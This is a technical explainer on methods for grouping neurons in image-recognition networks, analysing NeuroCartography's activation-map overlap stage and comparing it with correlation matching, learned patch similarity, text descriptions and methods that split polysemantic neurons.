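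With watermarks, the two agree. The nearest neighbours of watermark neuron 337 in layer mixed5b include neurons in mixed4c and mixed4e, and all the neighbours that Park and colleagues name also respond to watermarks. Within mixed5b, the finished grouping puts neuron 337 in a cluster with three others, one of which is also among its neighbours on the chart. The random pairs are what push the watermark neurons so far from everything else. (The exact distance on the chart means less, since flattening vectors to two dimensions distorts the gaps between distant groups.)

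ConceptEvo goes further and uses shared top images as evidence that neurons in different networks detect the same concept. It gives each image a vector, then places a neuron from a new network at the average of its top images' vectors. ConceptEvo argues that averaging strengthens whatever the images have in common, such as a car wheel, while backgrounds and paint colours vary and cancel out. This works for backgrounds that vary at random, but if most of a wheel neuron's top images also show a road, averaging strengthens the road along with the wheel.

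## How does comparing activation maps split the groups?

In a photograph of a car on a road, a car neuron is active over the car and a road neuron over the road. NeuroCartography's second stage uses this difference to split the coarse groups. Within each group, it compares the neurons' activation maps and joins two neurons if their active areas mostly overlap on at least one photograph.

### The procedure

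The second stage works on one coarse group at a time. It pools the top images of all the neurons in the group and randomly draws up to $t = 100$ images from the pool. Park and colleagues sample from the top images because many ImageNet images don't activate a given neuron at all, and comparing blank maps would be useless.

For each sampled photograph, the system marks every cell of a neuron's map as true if the activation there is above 0 and false if it isn't. Let $Q_i(x)$ be the set of true cells for neuron $i$ on photograph $x$. The overlap between neurons $i$ and $j$ on that photograph is the Jaccard similarity of their true cells:

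$$O_x(i,j) = \frac{|Q_i(x) \cap Q_j(x)|}{|Q_i(x) \cup Q_j(x)|}.$$

If neither neuron is active anywhere on the photograph, the overlap counts as 0.

The system then applies the same min-hashing and banding as in the first stage, except that it shuffles the cells of the grid instead of the photographs. It computes 300 min-hash values for each neuron on each photograph and splits them into $b = 20$ bands of $r = 15$ values. Two neurons match on a photograph if all 15 values agree in at least one band. They join the same final group if they match on at least one of the sampled photographs.

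### A car and a road on a grid

Activation maps in the last layers of InceptionV1 are 7 by 7 cells. In this invented 7-by-7 example, C marks a cell where only the car neuron is active, R a cell where only the road neuron is active, and B a cell where both are.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
R  C  C  C  C  C  R
R  C  C  C  C  C  R
R  C  C  C  C  C  R
R  C  B  B  B  C  R
R  R  R  R  R  R  R
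```

The car neuron is active on 20 cells and the road neuron on 18. They share the 3 cells where road is visible under the car. Together they cover 35 cells, so their overlap is 3/35, or 0.09. Even if the overlap were the same on all 100 sampled photographs, the chance of these two neurons joining would be below one in a trillion.

A second car neuron is active on 19 cells, 17 of which it shares with the first. Together they cover 22 cells, so their overlap is 17/22, or 0.77. They have a 34% chance of matching on this photograph and are practically certain to match on at least one of 100 photographs like it. The first stage would have scored the two pairs equally if each shared 50 top images.

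### How much overlap is enough?

In the first stage, two neurons have a 50% chance of sharing a bucket when their similarity is only about 0.07. The second stage is much stricter. On one photograph, two neurons with overlap $s$ match with probability $1 - (1 - s^{15})^{20}$, which reaches 50% at an overlap of about 0.8.

Matching on any photograph is easier than matching on a particular one. If the overlap is the same on 100 photographs, and the system shuffles the cells independently for each, then 100 photographs with 20 bands each work like 2,000 bands:

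$$P(\text{joined}) = 1 - (1 - s^{15})^{2000}.$$

| Overlap | Chance of matching on one photograph | Chance of joining over 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The point of even odds therefore falls from 0.8 to about 0.6. Two neurons that are each active on 20 cells have an overlap of 0.6 if they share 15 of them. (If the system reuses the same shuffles for every photograph, the results are less independent and the point lies somewhere in between. Park and colleagues don't say which they did.)

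Accepting a pair that matches in any one of several tests makes every pair more likely to be accepted, including dissimilar ones (Leskovec, 2025, *CS246* lecture slides). NeuroCartography applies this rule twice, once across bands and once across photographs.

Real overlaps vary between photographs, so the outcome depends mostly on the photographs with the highest overlap. Two neurons that overlap by 0.3 on 99 photographs and by 0.9 on the hundredth have a 99% chance of joining.

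The requirement is this lenient because the 100 photographs have to cover the whole group. A group of 20 neurons might have 2,000 different top images among them, so each neuron would have only about 10 of its own in the sample. If two car neurons shared 50 top images, the sample would include two or three of those. Requiring a high average overlap over all 100 photographs would mostly test the two neurons on pictures that excite other members of the group.

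### Which settings matter

Park and colleagues tried samples of 50 to 200 photographs and saw little change in the groups. They also tried 5 to 32 bands and saw no change beyond 20. The formula predicts this stability for almost any network. With the other settings fixed, going from 50 to 200 photographs moves the point of even odds only from 0.62 to 0.56, and going from 5 to 32 bands moves it only from 0.64 to 0.57.

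The number of values per band matters far more. Park and colleagues tried 2 to 30 values per band, and over that range the point of even odds rises from about 0.02 to 0.77. With 2 values per band, even the car and road neurons in the grid above would almost certainly join. They picked 15 by eye, as they had picked 3 for the first stage, so how finely the second stage splits the groups depends largely on judgement.

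### The curve detectors

Park and colleagues report one case, the curve detectors, in which the first stage grouped a set of neurons and the second stage separated them. They attribute the separation to each detector's high selectivity for orientation, which makes the active regions differ. On a photograph of a wheel, for example, each detector is active along a different part of the rim. Their other example, cars and roads, is hypothetical.

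*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied the ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b. Each one responds most strongly to curves in its preferred orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away. Neighbouring detectors respond to overlapping ranges of orientations, so their activation maps should overlap too.

Neuron 379, the detector that Cammarata and colleagues examined most closely, stops firing when a curve is roughly 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. If all ten detectors behave this way and are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, each is active over 90 degrees of the rim of a large wheel. Two neighbours then share 54 of the 126 degrees they cover together, an overlap of 0.43. With 15 values per band, their chance of joining is below 1%, even over 100 photographs of wheels.

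With 8 values per band, the chance would be about 90%. Links between neighbours could then chain most of the ten detectors into one group. Park and colleagues' range of 2 to 30 includes settings that would probably have kept the family together, so the separation depends on their choice of setting as well as on the neurons.

### Did the second stage break up a real family?

The case that the curve detectors belong together is strong. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe them as ten rotated copies of one feature. Let $f(x)$ be the list of the ten detectors' activations at some position in image $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation around that position. Then, approximately,

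$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

On the left, $g$ rotates the image, while on the right it reorders the ten activations, moving each detector's value to the detector for the rotated orientation. Researchers can test this by rotating a picture that excites one detector and checking whether the others fire in turn.

The weights have the same symmetry. Earlier detectors excite a curve detector in mixed3b if they have the same orientation and inhibit it if they have the opposite one, and this pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next. The following layer combines curves of different orientations into a detector for large circles. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a hand-built network whose curve neurons respond much like the real ones across a range of orientations and radii, which suggests that the ten detectors have much in common. *Identifying and interpreting tuning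 dimensions in deep networks* (2020) treats orientation as a "tuning dimension" of the curve detectors, a property of the image that changes with the neurons' activations.

However, all of this is evidence that the detectors are related by rotation, not that they respond to the same thing. A detector for curves that open upwards is inactive on a curve that opens downwards. A group of all ten would mislead someone who wanted to know which neurons respond to a particular arch in a photograph. The second stage's grouping is correct for that purpose.

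The second stage's output is less useful than the first's for someone who wants a short summary of the layer. A person can name "curves" as easily as "curves at 30 degrees", and one group is easier to read than ten single neurons, but the second stage discards the group that the first stage found. A system could avoid this loss by keeping the coarse group as a parent and showing the finer groups inside it.

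NeuroCartography has another tool that recovers some of these relationships. When a user selects a neuron or group, the tool sets every cell of the corresponding activation maps to 1 and passes the result forward through the network. Park and colleagues did this with one curve detector in mixed3b and found other curve detectors in several layers. But the activity only moves forward, so the tool can't connect that detector to the other nine in mixed3b.

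Even the ten neurons aren't the whole family of curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps in the orientations they cover. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional features for curves in the missing orientations. These features are combinations of neurons, so a method that groups whole neurons can't include each feature as a separate member. Gorton presents these results as early examples rather than a systematic test.

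Splitting does more harm with flipped features. Olah and colleagues also describe separate detectors for dogs' heads facing left and right, which a later layer combines into a detector for heads facing either way. Most people would label both the left and right detectors "dog head", but a photograph of one dog would mostly activate one of them, so comparing maps would tend to separate them if the first stage hadn't already done so.

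### Weak activity counts as much as strong activity

Park and colleagues describe the true cells as the highly activated parts of a map, but the threshold is 0, so a barely active cell counts as much as the strongest one. Gorton notes that most positions in an image produce only small activations in InceptionV1.

Much of a neuron's activity can be weak. Neuron 379, for example, fires in 11% of cases across ImageNet, usually very weakly. Cammarata and colleagues found that its positive activations follow an exponential distribution. Among a million values drawn from such a distribution, about half would be below 5% of the largest. The second stage samples photographs that strongly excite at least one member of the group, so weak cells are probably less common there, but the system does nothing to exclude them.

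Weak activity does less harm if it comes from the same concept as strong activity, as it mostly seems to for neuron 379. Images that excite this neuron weakly tend to show imperfect curves, which are too flat or slightly off the neuron's preferred orientation. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. When the team weighted the images by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors, including curves too subtle for a person to notice, and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Neuron 379 is one of the best-understood neurons in the network, and others may be less consistent.

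A threshold of 0 can separate neurons that belong together or match neurons for different concepts. Suppose two neurons fire strongly on the same 10 cells, and each also fires weakly on 10 cells where the other doesn't. Their strong regions are identical, but their overlap is only 10/30, or 0.33, so they almost certainly won't join. If two neurons for different concepts are each slightly above 0 on 45 of the 49 cells, they must share at least 41. Their overlap is then at least 0.84, which gives them at least a 76% chance of matching on that photograph alone.

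The low threshold may also help with one of Park and colleagues' goals, grouping neurons for the faces of different dog breeds. A poodle-face neuron might fire only weakly on a terrier. A threshold of 0 counts that weak response in full, so the neuron's map can overlap with a terrier-face neuron's, whereas a high threshold could make the two look unrelated on every photograph of a single dog.

### Coarse maps and nested features

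Each cell of a 7 × 7 map corresponds to a step of about 32 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, the usual size for InceptionV1. The patch of the photograph that can affect a cell is much larger, and in the last layers it can be larger than the whole photograph. A road neuron can therefore be active at the centre of a car because there is road nearby, so location is less reliable evidence in the layers where neurons respond to whole objects. Maps in mixed3b, where the curve detectors are, have 28 × 28 cells, each affected by a smaller patch.

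Coarse maps also make the result depend on the size of the object. Suppose two dog-face neurons respond to the same faces, but one's active region is always one column to the right of the other's. If a face covers 5 × 5 cells, the neurons share 20 of their 30 active cells, an overlap of 0.67, and over 100 such photographs the method would almost certainly group them. If it covers 2 × 2 cells, they share 2 of 6, an overlap of 0.33, and they would almost certainly stay apart. Neurons for small objects are therefore harder to group than neurons for large ones, even if they respond to the same objects just as consistently.

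When one feature lies entirely inside another, the overlap is the smaller area divided by the larger. A nose neuron active on 2 cells inside a 12-cell face scores 0.17, so the method correctly separates noses from faces. But a face that covers 12 cells of a 16-cell head scores 0.75, which is enough to join a face neuron with a head neuron. The outcome also depends on framing, because in a close-up the face, head and fur may all fill the picture, making their maps hard to tell apart.

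### One photograph can join two neurons

Two neurons need only one match, so a single unusual photograph can put them in the same group. Close-ups carry this risk, as do photographs on which both neurons are barely active. If each neuron is above 0 on only one cell, and it is the same cell for both, their overlap is 1 and they match with certainty, however weak the activity.

A group of 20 neurons has 190 pairs, and the system compares each pair on up to 100 photographs, for a total of up to 19,000 comparisons. If one comparison in 10,000 produced a false match, the group would have about two false links. Chaining could then connect neurons that never matched directly, since neuron A might match B on one photograph and B might match C on another.

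As in the first stage, a polysemantic neuron can create such a chain even if no match is accidental. For example, neuron 55 could correctly match a cat neuron on one photograph and a car neuron on another.

In the standard use of hashing that Leskovec describes, neurons in the same bucket would only be candidates. A program would then compute their exact similarity and discard the false matches. Park and colleagues describe no such check after the second stage, although it would take little computation. For a group of fewer than about 240 neurons, comparing every pair of maps directly takes fewer steps than computing the 300 min-hash values, if neurons are active on about 40% of cells, as in the grid above.

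Requiring matches on 10 of the 100 photographs instead of 1 would also help, because a single odd photograph could no longer join two neurons. For neurons whose overlap is the same everywhere, this would raise the point of even odds only from about 0.6 to 0.7. But the stricter rule would be harder to meet for pairs with few informative photographs in the sample, which is a particular problem in large groups.

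### Neurons that the first stage separated

The second stage compares activation maps only within a coarse group, so it can't join neurons that the first stage put in different groups. It could miss the match between the sports-car neuron and the van neuron, which the first stage would rarely link directly, even though their maps might overlap by 0.8 on any ordinary photograph of a car.

If a third car neuron shares enough top images with both neurons in such a pair, and the first stage merges chains, all three enter the same coarse group and the second stage can compare their maps.

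## What else can tell apart neurons that respond to the same inputs?

NeuroCartography's second stage checks only whether each cell of an activation map is above 0. Other methods correlate the exact values in the maps, train a network to compare the image patches that excite each neuron, or compare written descriptions of the neurons. Unlike NeuroCartography's grouping, all of these methods can compare neurons in different layers.

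### Correlating the full maps

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) introduced the method for matching neurons between separately trained networks. The method runs both networks on the same images and enlarges the smaller activation maps to the size of the larger ones. It then computes the Pearson correlation over every position in every image. If $F^j_{i,x}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at position $x$ in image $i$, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the correlation of neurons $j$ and $k$ is

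$$r(j,k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,x} \frac{(F^j_{i,x} - \mu_j)(F^k_{i,x} - \mu_k)}{\sigma_j \, \sigma_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of images times the number of positions. (The 2023 paper prints the formula without the $1/N$. This is presumably a slip, since neurons with larger maps would then score higher.)

Correlation largely solves the problem of weak activations. In the earlier example, two neurons fired strongly on the same 10 cells and weakly on different ones, and their overlap was only 0.33. If the weak activations are 5% as large as the strong ones, their correlation on a 7 × 7 map is above 0.99.

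It also separates the car neuron from the road neuron. If we simplify the earlier grid by setting every active cell to 1 and every other cell to 0, the car and road neurons have a correlation of −0.37 on that photograph, and the two car neurons have a correlation of 0.79. Both correlations are higher over a whole dataset, because most photographs contain neither cars nor roads and both neurons are 0 throughout them. If two thirds of the car photographs also show roads, as in the earlier example, the correlations are about 0.11 and 0.87. The gap is mostly due to position, since reducing each map to its maximum before correlating would raise the car and road neurons' correlation from 0.11 to 0.67.

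Nested features remain a problem. A face neuron active on 12 cells of a 16-cell head would also have a correlation of about 0.87 with the head neuron, so no correlation threshold could reliably group the two car neurons while keeping the face and head neurons apart.

### Matching neurons between networks

*Rosetta Neurons* matches two neurons if each is among the other's $K = 5$ most correlated neurons (mutual nearest neighbours), rather than setting a threshold. The paper compares three image generators and five image-recognition networks, which were variously trained with class labels, captions or no labels. A generator starts from random numbers rather than a photograph, so the method generates 1,600 images and shows them to the recognition networks.

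A comparison typically yields about 50 shared concepts. For images of the ImageNet class "tench", a kind of fish, they include the fish itself and a person's head, hand and shirt, along with contours and shading. The method assigns the fish and the hand to different concepts even though they appear in the same pictures. A list of top images can't provide this kind of separation. The paper illustrates it with examples but doesn't measure how often the method succeeds.

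The generators also help identify what a neuron responds to. The method starts from several random points and searches for generated images that reproduce a chosen activation map. One neuron seemed to respond to hats, but the resulting images showed that it responded to the colour red.

To group neurons within one network, the paper matches a generator with itself and puts two neurons in the same cluster if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. This rule sets no minimum similarity, so the result depends on which other neurons exist. If a network has ten car neurons, a road neuron is unlikely to be among the five nearest to any of them. If it has only one car neuron and few other neurons for things found near cars, the road neuron could be a mutual neighbour even with a correlation of 0.11. Because each neuron can match at most five others, a group of 20 can form only through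 chains of matches.

Where neurons fire can also be misleading. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, matched neurons in a generator and a recognition network both fired where the tongue would usually be. The paper suggests they had learned to associate the tongue with its usual surroundings. Two networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same association, so their agreement doesn't show that the neurons respond to the tongue itself.

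### The same matching in larger networks

In their 2026 follow-up, Dravid and colleagues used the same correlation with a stricter rule, $K = 1$, so each neuron has at most one partner. They compared language models on about 10 million tokens and image models on 50,000 generated images. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, which usually generate an image over many steps, but the new method worked on versions that need only one step.

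They tested whether searching so many neurons could have produced the matches by chance. When they shuffled one network's activations, so that the correlation compared unrelated positions, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow steadily with model size. Untrained networks also produced few matches. This is good evidence that most matches reflect shared responses to the inputs.

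Matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. For image models, Dravid and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each neuron's top 20 images and activation maps and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share that passed this test rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for other neurons. In language models, the strongest responses of matched neurons shifted towards code and mathematics.

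GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. When Dravid and colleagues asked it which of 10 new images would excite a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because five of the images came from just below the neuron's top 20 and five from the bottom half of its ranking. GPT-5.4's errors could produce the trend by themselves only if they varied with model size, and in opposite directions for the two kinds of neuron.

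Dravid and colleagues also offer a simple model of what the correlation measures. Suppose two neurons in different networks respond to one shared feature, and each also responds to other features that differ between the networks. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the variance that each neuron gets from the shared feature, divided by the variance it gets from everything else. Then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}}.$$

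If the shared feature accounts for half of each neuron's variance, $s = s' = 1$ and the correlation is 0.5. If it accounts for nine tenths, the correlation is 0.9. Neurons that mix many concepts are therefore harder to match. But the model assumes that different features are uncorrelated, so it doesn't cover features that tend to occur together, such as cars and roads.

The choice of images still affects which neurons match. Dravid and colleagues matched two recognition networks once on real images and once on generated ones, and the two sets of matches had a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.8. Generated images produced 93% as many matches, so about one in seven of the matches from real images must have been lost. The number of matches also doesn't always grow with size. DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels, showed no clear trend, perhaps because its training puts extra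 constraints on the middle layers.

The stricter rule can leave groups incomplete. If a network has several nearly identical car neurons, the rule may match one of them to the only available partner and leave the others unmatched. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that correlation finds real similarities than that it finds complete groups.

### Training a network to compare patches

*VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for finding why an image classifier does badly on certain kinds of pictures. Its main example is a classifier that predicts whether a person is smiling. Many of the classifier's neurons respond to similar things, so the tool groups them to help users focus on distinct concepts.

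For each neuron, the tool takes the 10 images that excite it most and cuts 32 random patches from each, 30 pixels square. It runs the patches through the classifier and keeps the 10 that excite the neuron most. A copy of the classifier then learns to turn each patch into a vector $V$ of length 1. Its training data are 10,000 pairs of patches from the same neuron and 10,000 pairs from different neurons, and it minimises

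$$L = -\sum_{\text{same neuron}} \log(V_i \cdot V_j) \; - \sum_{\text{different neurons}} \log(1 - V'_i \cdot V'_j).$$

The first sum pulls the vectors of patches from the same neuron towards an inner product of 1, and the second pushes the vectors of patches from different neurons towards 0.

After training, the tool goes through the neurons one at a time. It compares each neuron's patches with patches sampled from the existing clusters and finds the cluster with the highest inner product. If that inner product is above 0.9, the neuron joins the cluster; otherwise it starts a new one. Lee and colleagues set the threshold high to avoid grouping neurons for different concepts.

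The patches also reflect where in an image a neuron responds. A patch of a car door and a patch of asphalt look different even in the same photograph, so the tool should usually separate the car neuron from the road neuron. It could also join a sports-car neuron and a van neuron that share no top images, if their patches show similar wheels. But a 30-pixel patch is too small for some concepts. A neuron for whole cars might respond best to patches of wheels and be grouped with the wheel neurons. A patch of a wheel may also include some of the road beneath it.

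A more basic problem with the loss is that its negative pairs come from different neurons, which may share a concept. Patches from two car neurons count as a negative pair, just as patches from a car neuron and a road neuron do.

How much harm this does depends on whether the network can tell the patches apart. Suppose $m$ of $N$ neurons share a concept and their patches are indistinguishable. The network sees such patches in both positive and negative pairs, and the inner product that minimises the loss for them is

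$$V_i \cdot V_j = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{m-1}{N-1}}.$$

For 10 car neurons out of 500, this is 0.98, well above the threshold. It falls below 0.9 only if more than about 11% of the neurons share the concept. The problem is worse if the patches differ slightly, for example because one neuron prefers red cars and another blue ones. The network can then reduce the loss by learning that difference and separating the two neurons, even though both respond to cars.

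The network may not learn many such distinctions, because the 10,000 negative examples cover at most 8% of the pairs among 500 neurons. For the rest, the result depends on how well the network generalises from other neurons. Lee and colleagues illustrate the tool with two hypothetical users and don't measure how often its clusters are right.

### Comparing written descriptions

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron in text, using a method called Describe-and-Dissect. The method adds crops of the most active image regions to the dataset, then collects the images and crops that activate the neuron most. One model captions each of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, writes five candidate descriptions of what the captions have in common. An image generator then makes 10 pictures for each candidate, and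 the method chooses a final description mainly by how strongly the pictures activate the neuron.

Bai and colleagues group neurons by comparing the neurons' candidate descriptions. They use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each description into a vector. The similarity of two neurons is the average inner product between one neuron's vectors and the other's, and two neurons count as similar if this average is at least 0.8. Each neuron belongs to exactly one group.

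Bai and colleagues applied this grouping to a network for aerial photographs and then removed the neurons whose concept no other neuron shared, which made up 23% to 59% of a layer. After they retrained the final classifier, accuracy was 71.1% to 72.0%, compared with 71.6% for the full network and 69.0% to 71.0% when they removed neurons at random. Without retraining, accuracy fell as low as 49.5%, but this was still 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than with random removal. So the ungrouped neurons seem to matter less than the average neuron, but they aren't useless. The experiment doesn't test whether each group represents one concept.

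A wrong description can separate a neuron from its group or put it in another. If 80% of descriptions were right and the errors were independent, both descriptions would be right for only 64% of pairs. Vague descriptions are especially likely to create false groups. Bai and colleagues report that their method tends to give neurons with no clear concept a generic label such as "patterned items", and several of these neurons could form a group with only the label in common.

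Even correct descriptions of the same neuron can use different words. From an existing collection in which three people had described each neuron, Bai and colleagues selected neurons on which at least two people roughly agreed. Descriptions of the same neuron had an average CLIP similarity of only 0.79, so many pairs would miss the 0.8 threshold. The single word "depictions", used for every neuron, also averaged 0.79 against the human descriptions, so a score near 0.8 does little to distinguish a real match from a generic description.

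The text also varies between runs. In two runs on one layer of the aerial network, Bai and colleagues removed 59% and 51% of the neurons as ungrouped.

In a more extreme example, "fishing" was the most common label in one layer of a satellite image classifier. It covered 42% of the layer's neurons, and removing all of them left the accuracy for every class exactly the same. Bai and colleagues conclude that these neurons are irrelevant to the task. The neurons may never fire on the test images. If they also never fired on the images used to describe them, their "top images" would be arbitrary, and they could all get the same label from the same arbitrary set of images. Checking for inactive neurons before describing them would show whether this happened.

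The captions are the main risk for the car and road neurons, because if both neurons' top images show cars on roads, the captioning model may write "a car driving down a road" for both. The crops help, because a crop around the road neuron's active region should contain mostly road. But the method also keeps the full images, and an image generator asked for a road may well draw cars on it.

### Cost and reach

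The table compares these methods with NeuroCartography's map overlap.

| Method | Car and road neurons | Main cost | Outside models | Comparison across layers or networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlap | Separates them if they fire in different places | One pass over the images | None | Neither, as NeuroCartography uses it |
| Map correlation | Separates them with a suitable threshold, but may join them as mutual neighbours | One pass per network, then all pairs | None for recognition networks | Both |
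| Learned patch similarity | Separates them if the patches show only one of the two | Training a network on 20,000 pairs | None, only a copy of the classifier | Layers, and networks in principle |
| Written descriptions | Separates them if the descriptions name different things | About 39 seconds per neuron | Captioner, language model, image generator and CLIP | Both in principle |

Correlating maps takes a lot of computing time mainly for large networks. Dravid and colleagues needed 4 to 192 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for each pair of models. A single layer of InceptionV1 has at most about half a million pairs of neurons. A modern GPU could correlate them over all of ImageNet in minutes once it had the maps. Describing 1,000 neurons would take about 11 hours on the older GPU that Bai and colleagues used.

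NeuroCartography already computes the maps for its second stage, so replacing the overlap with a correlation would take little extra work and would reduce the influence of weak activity. Descriptions are probably more useful for naming groups than for forming them, because a bad name is easier to notice and correct than a bad group.

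## What happens to a neuron that responds to several concepts?

A method that puts each neuron in exactly one group cannot correctly place a polysemantic neuron such as neuron 55, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Grouping it with either the cat neurons or the car neurons ignores part of what it does, and leaving it ungrouped omits its connection to both. NeuroCartography has this limitation because both of its stages treat a neuron as one unit.

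Researchers usually split the neuron's responses before grouping. A program divides the images that activate the neuron most strongly into clusters, such as one of cats and one of cars, and then groups the clusters instead of the neurons. Because each cluster is assigned to one group separately, the neuron can belong to several groups.

Splitting a neuron can also reveal matches that could be missed if it were kept whole. In the earlier example of a neuron with only 20 car images among its top 200, NeuroCartography's first stage had about a 25% chance of linking it to a car neuron that listed all 20. If those 20 images formed a separate list, its Jaccard similarity with the car neuron's list would be 20/200, or 0.1, and the chance would rise to 86%.

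The hard part is deciding which images belong together when nobody has labelled them.

### Clustering by the layer's activations

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compared a neuron's top images by how the whole layer responded to them. They used a late layer with 2,048 channels in Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. From a sample of 130 images per ImageNet class, they took the 100 that activated a chosen neuron most strongly. They averaged each channel's activation map, which gave a vector of 2,048 numbers for each image.

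They then applied agglomerative clustering, the kind of repeated merging NeuroX uses on neurons, and stopped it at a chosen distance to get the number of clusters. K-means assigned the images to that many clusters. After removing outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, they averaged the vectors in each cluster and scaled the average to length 1. The result, which they call a concept vector, is a direction in the space of all 2,048 neurons, so it describes a pattern across the layer rather than a part of the original neuron.

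Neuron 35, for example, responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images show a net-like pattern. The method found three clusters and dropped the net cluster because it had too few images. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after cleaning, so the two remaining concept vectors describe about half of the neuron's strongest responses.

O'Mahony and colleagues also tested concepts from the first eight neurons on eight people, three of them experts. Participants had to spot an intruder among images that matched one concept vector, and all of them answered all four questions correctly. They also agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the clusters look coherent, though the test was very small. A cluster's images also aligned better with their concept vector than with the neuron's own direction, but this is weaker evidence because the normalised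 average of a set of vectors is always the direction with the highest average projection.

### Clustering by what drives the neuron

A layer's activations describe everything in a photograph, including things that don't affect a given neuron. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) give the example of a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Its top images can have very different activation vectors because some also contain aeroplanes or boats.

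Their solution is to cluster the images by the neuron's circuit, meaning the neurons in earlier layers that make it fire. For neuron $k$ and each neuron $i$ in the layer below, they compute

$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the two activations. The derivative measures how much $A_k$ would change if $A_i$ rose slightly, so $R_i$ is large only if neuron $i$ is active and neuron $k$ depends on it.

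In an invented example, neuron $k$ takes input from three neurons in the layer below. It gives the whiskers and wheels neurons a weight of 1 and the sky neuron a weight of 0.

| Photograph | Whiskers | Wheels | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat outdoors | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Car outdoors | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The outdoor cat's activations are 7.1 away from the car's and 8 away from the indoor cat's, so clustering would pair the outdoor cat with the car. Multiplying each column by its weight sets the sky column to 0. The two cats then have identical vectors, both 7.1 away from the car's.

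Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, using each neuron's top 100 images. They split the images into two clusters with K-means, once by circuit and once by activation. They cropped each image to the part that excited the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. In ResNet-101, clustering by circuit gave crops that were more alike within clusters and more different between clusters than clustering by activation did. The other ResNets showed the same trend, as did splits into three, four or five clusters. Distances between pairs of images also agreed better with CLIP's distances when measured by circuit than by activation.

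This comparison supports the objection to whole-image activations, but it doesn't show that circuits are the only solution. Dreyer and colleagues also clustered the crops directly, using vectors from the image model DINOv2, and got slightly better results than with circuits. Removing the irrelevant parts of the picture may therefore matter most. Circuits do this with less computation, since they need only a partial backward pass. All of these results also rely on CLIP for evaluation, with no human test.

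### NeurFlow: splitting neurons and then grouping the parts

Neither of these methods groups neurons. *NeurFlow*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, splits each neuron into parts and then groups the parts across neurons. It explains one class at a time, such as "bee", starting with the photographs that the network assigns to that class. It cuts these into about 2,500 patches of three sizes, the largest of which is the whole photograph. It defines a neuron's "concept" as the 50 patches that activate the neuron most.

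The method first looks for the neurons that matter. Starting from the output neuron for the class, it searches the layer below for a small set of "core concept neurons" whose removal would most change the output neuron's top patches. If $V_a$ is the set of top patches for neuron $a$, and $V_a^{-S}$ is the set after removing the neurons in $S$, the core neurons are

$$S_a = \arg\min_{|S| \le \tau} \left| V_a^{-S} \cap V_a \right|,$$

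with $\tau = 16$ by default. A layer of 2,048 channels has more than $10^{39}$ possible sets of 16, so the method can't try them all. It scores each neuron with integrated gradients instead. This technique raises the neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value in 50 steps, averages the effect on neuron $a$ per unit of activation, and multiplies the average by the activation. The 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores become the core neurons. The search then repeats for each of them, one layer further down.

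Next, the method splits each core neuron's 50 patches into "semantic groups". As in the work of O'Mahony and colleagues, it represents each patch as a vector of mean activations across a layer, then divides the patches by agglomerative clustering. Irrelevant background is less of a problem with patches, because a small patch contains less of it.

Finally, the method averages the vectors in each semantic group and clusters these averages across all core neurons of the same target. Two neurons join the same group if each has a semantic group in the same cluster.

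Suppose neuron A responds to cat faces and car fronts, neuron B to cat faces and flowers, and neuron C to car fronts and windows. The final step would give these clusters:

| Cluster | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car fronts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flowers | No | Yes | No |
| Windows | No | No | Yes |

Neurons A and B respond alike to cat faces but differently to everything else. A shares one group with B and another with neuron C, but B and C are never grouped together, because the image patches that link A to B are different from those that link A to C. NeuroCartography's first stage could put all three in one group by connecting B to C through A.

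The groups can also help a person tell which of a neuron's meanings is present in a new picture. For a patch $v$ and a group $G$, *NeurFlow* computes the geometric mean of the neurons' activations, each divided by its maximum:

$$M(v, G) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{s \in G} \log \left| \frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max \phi_s} \right| \right).$$

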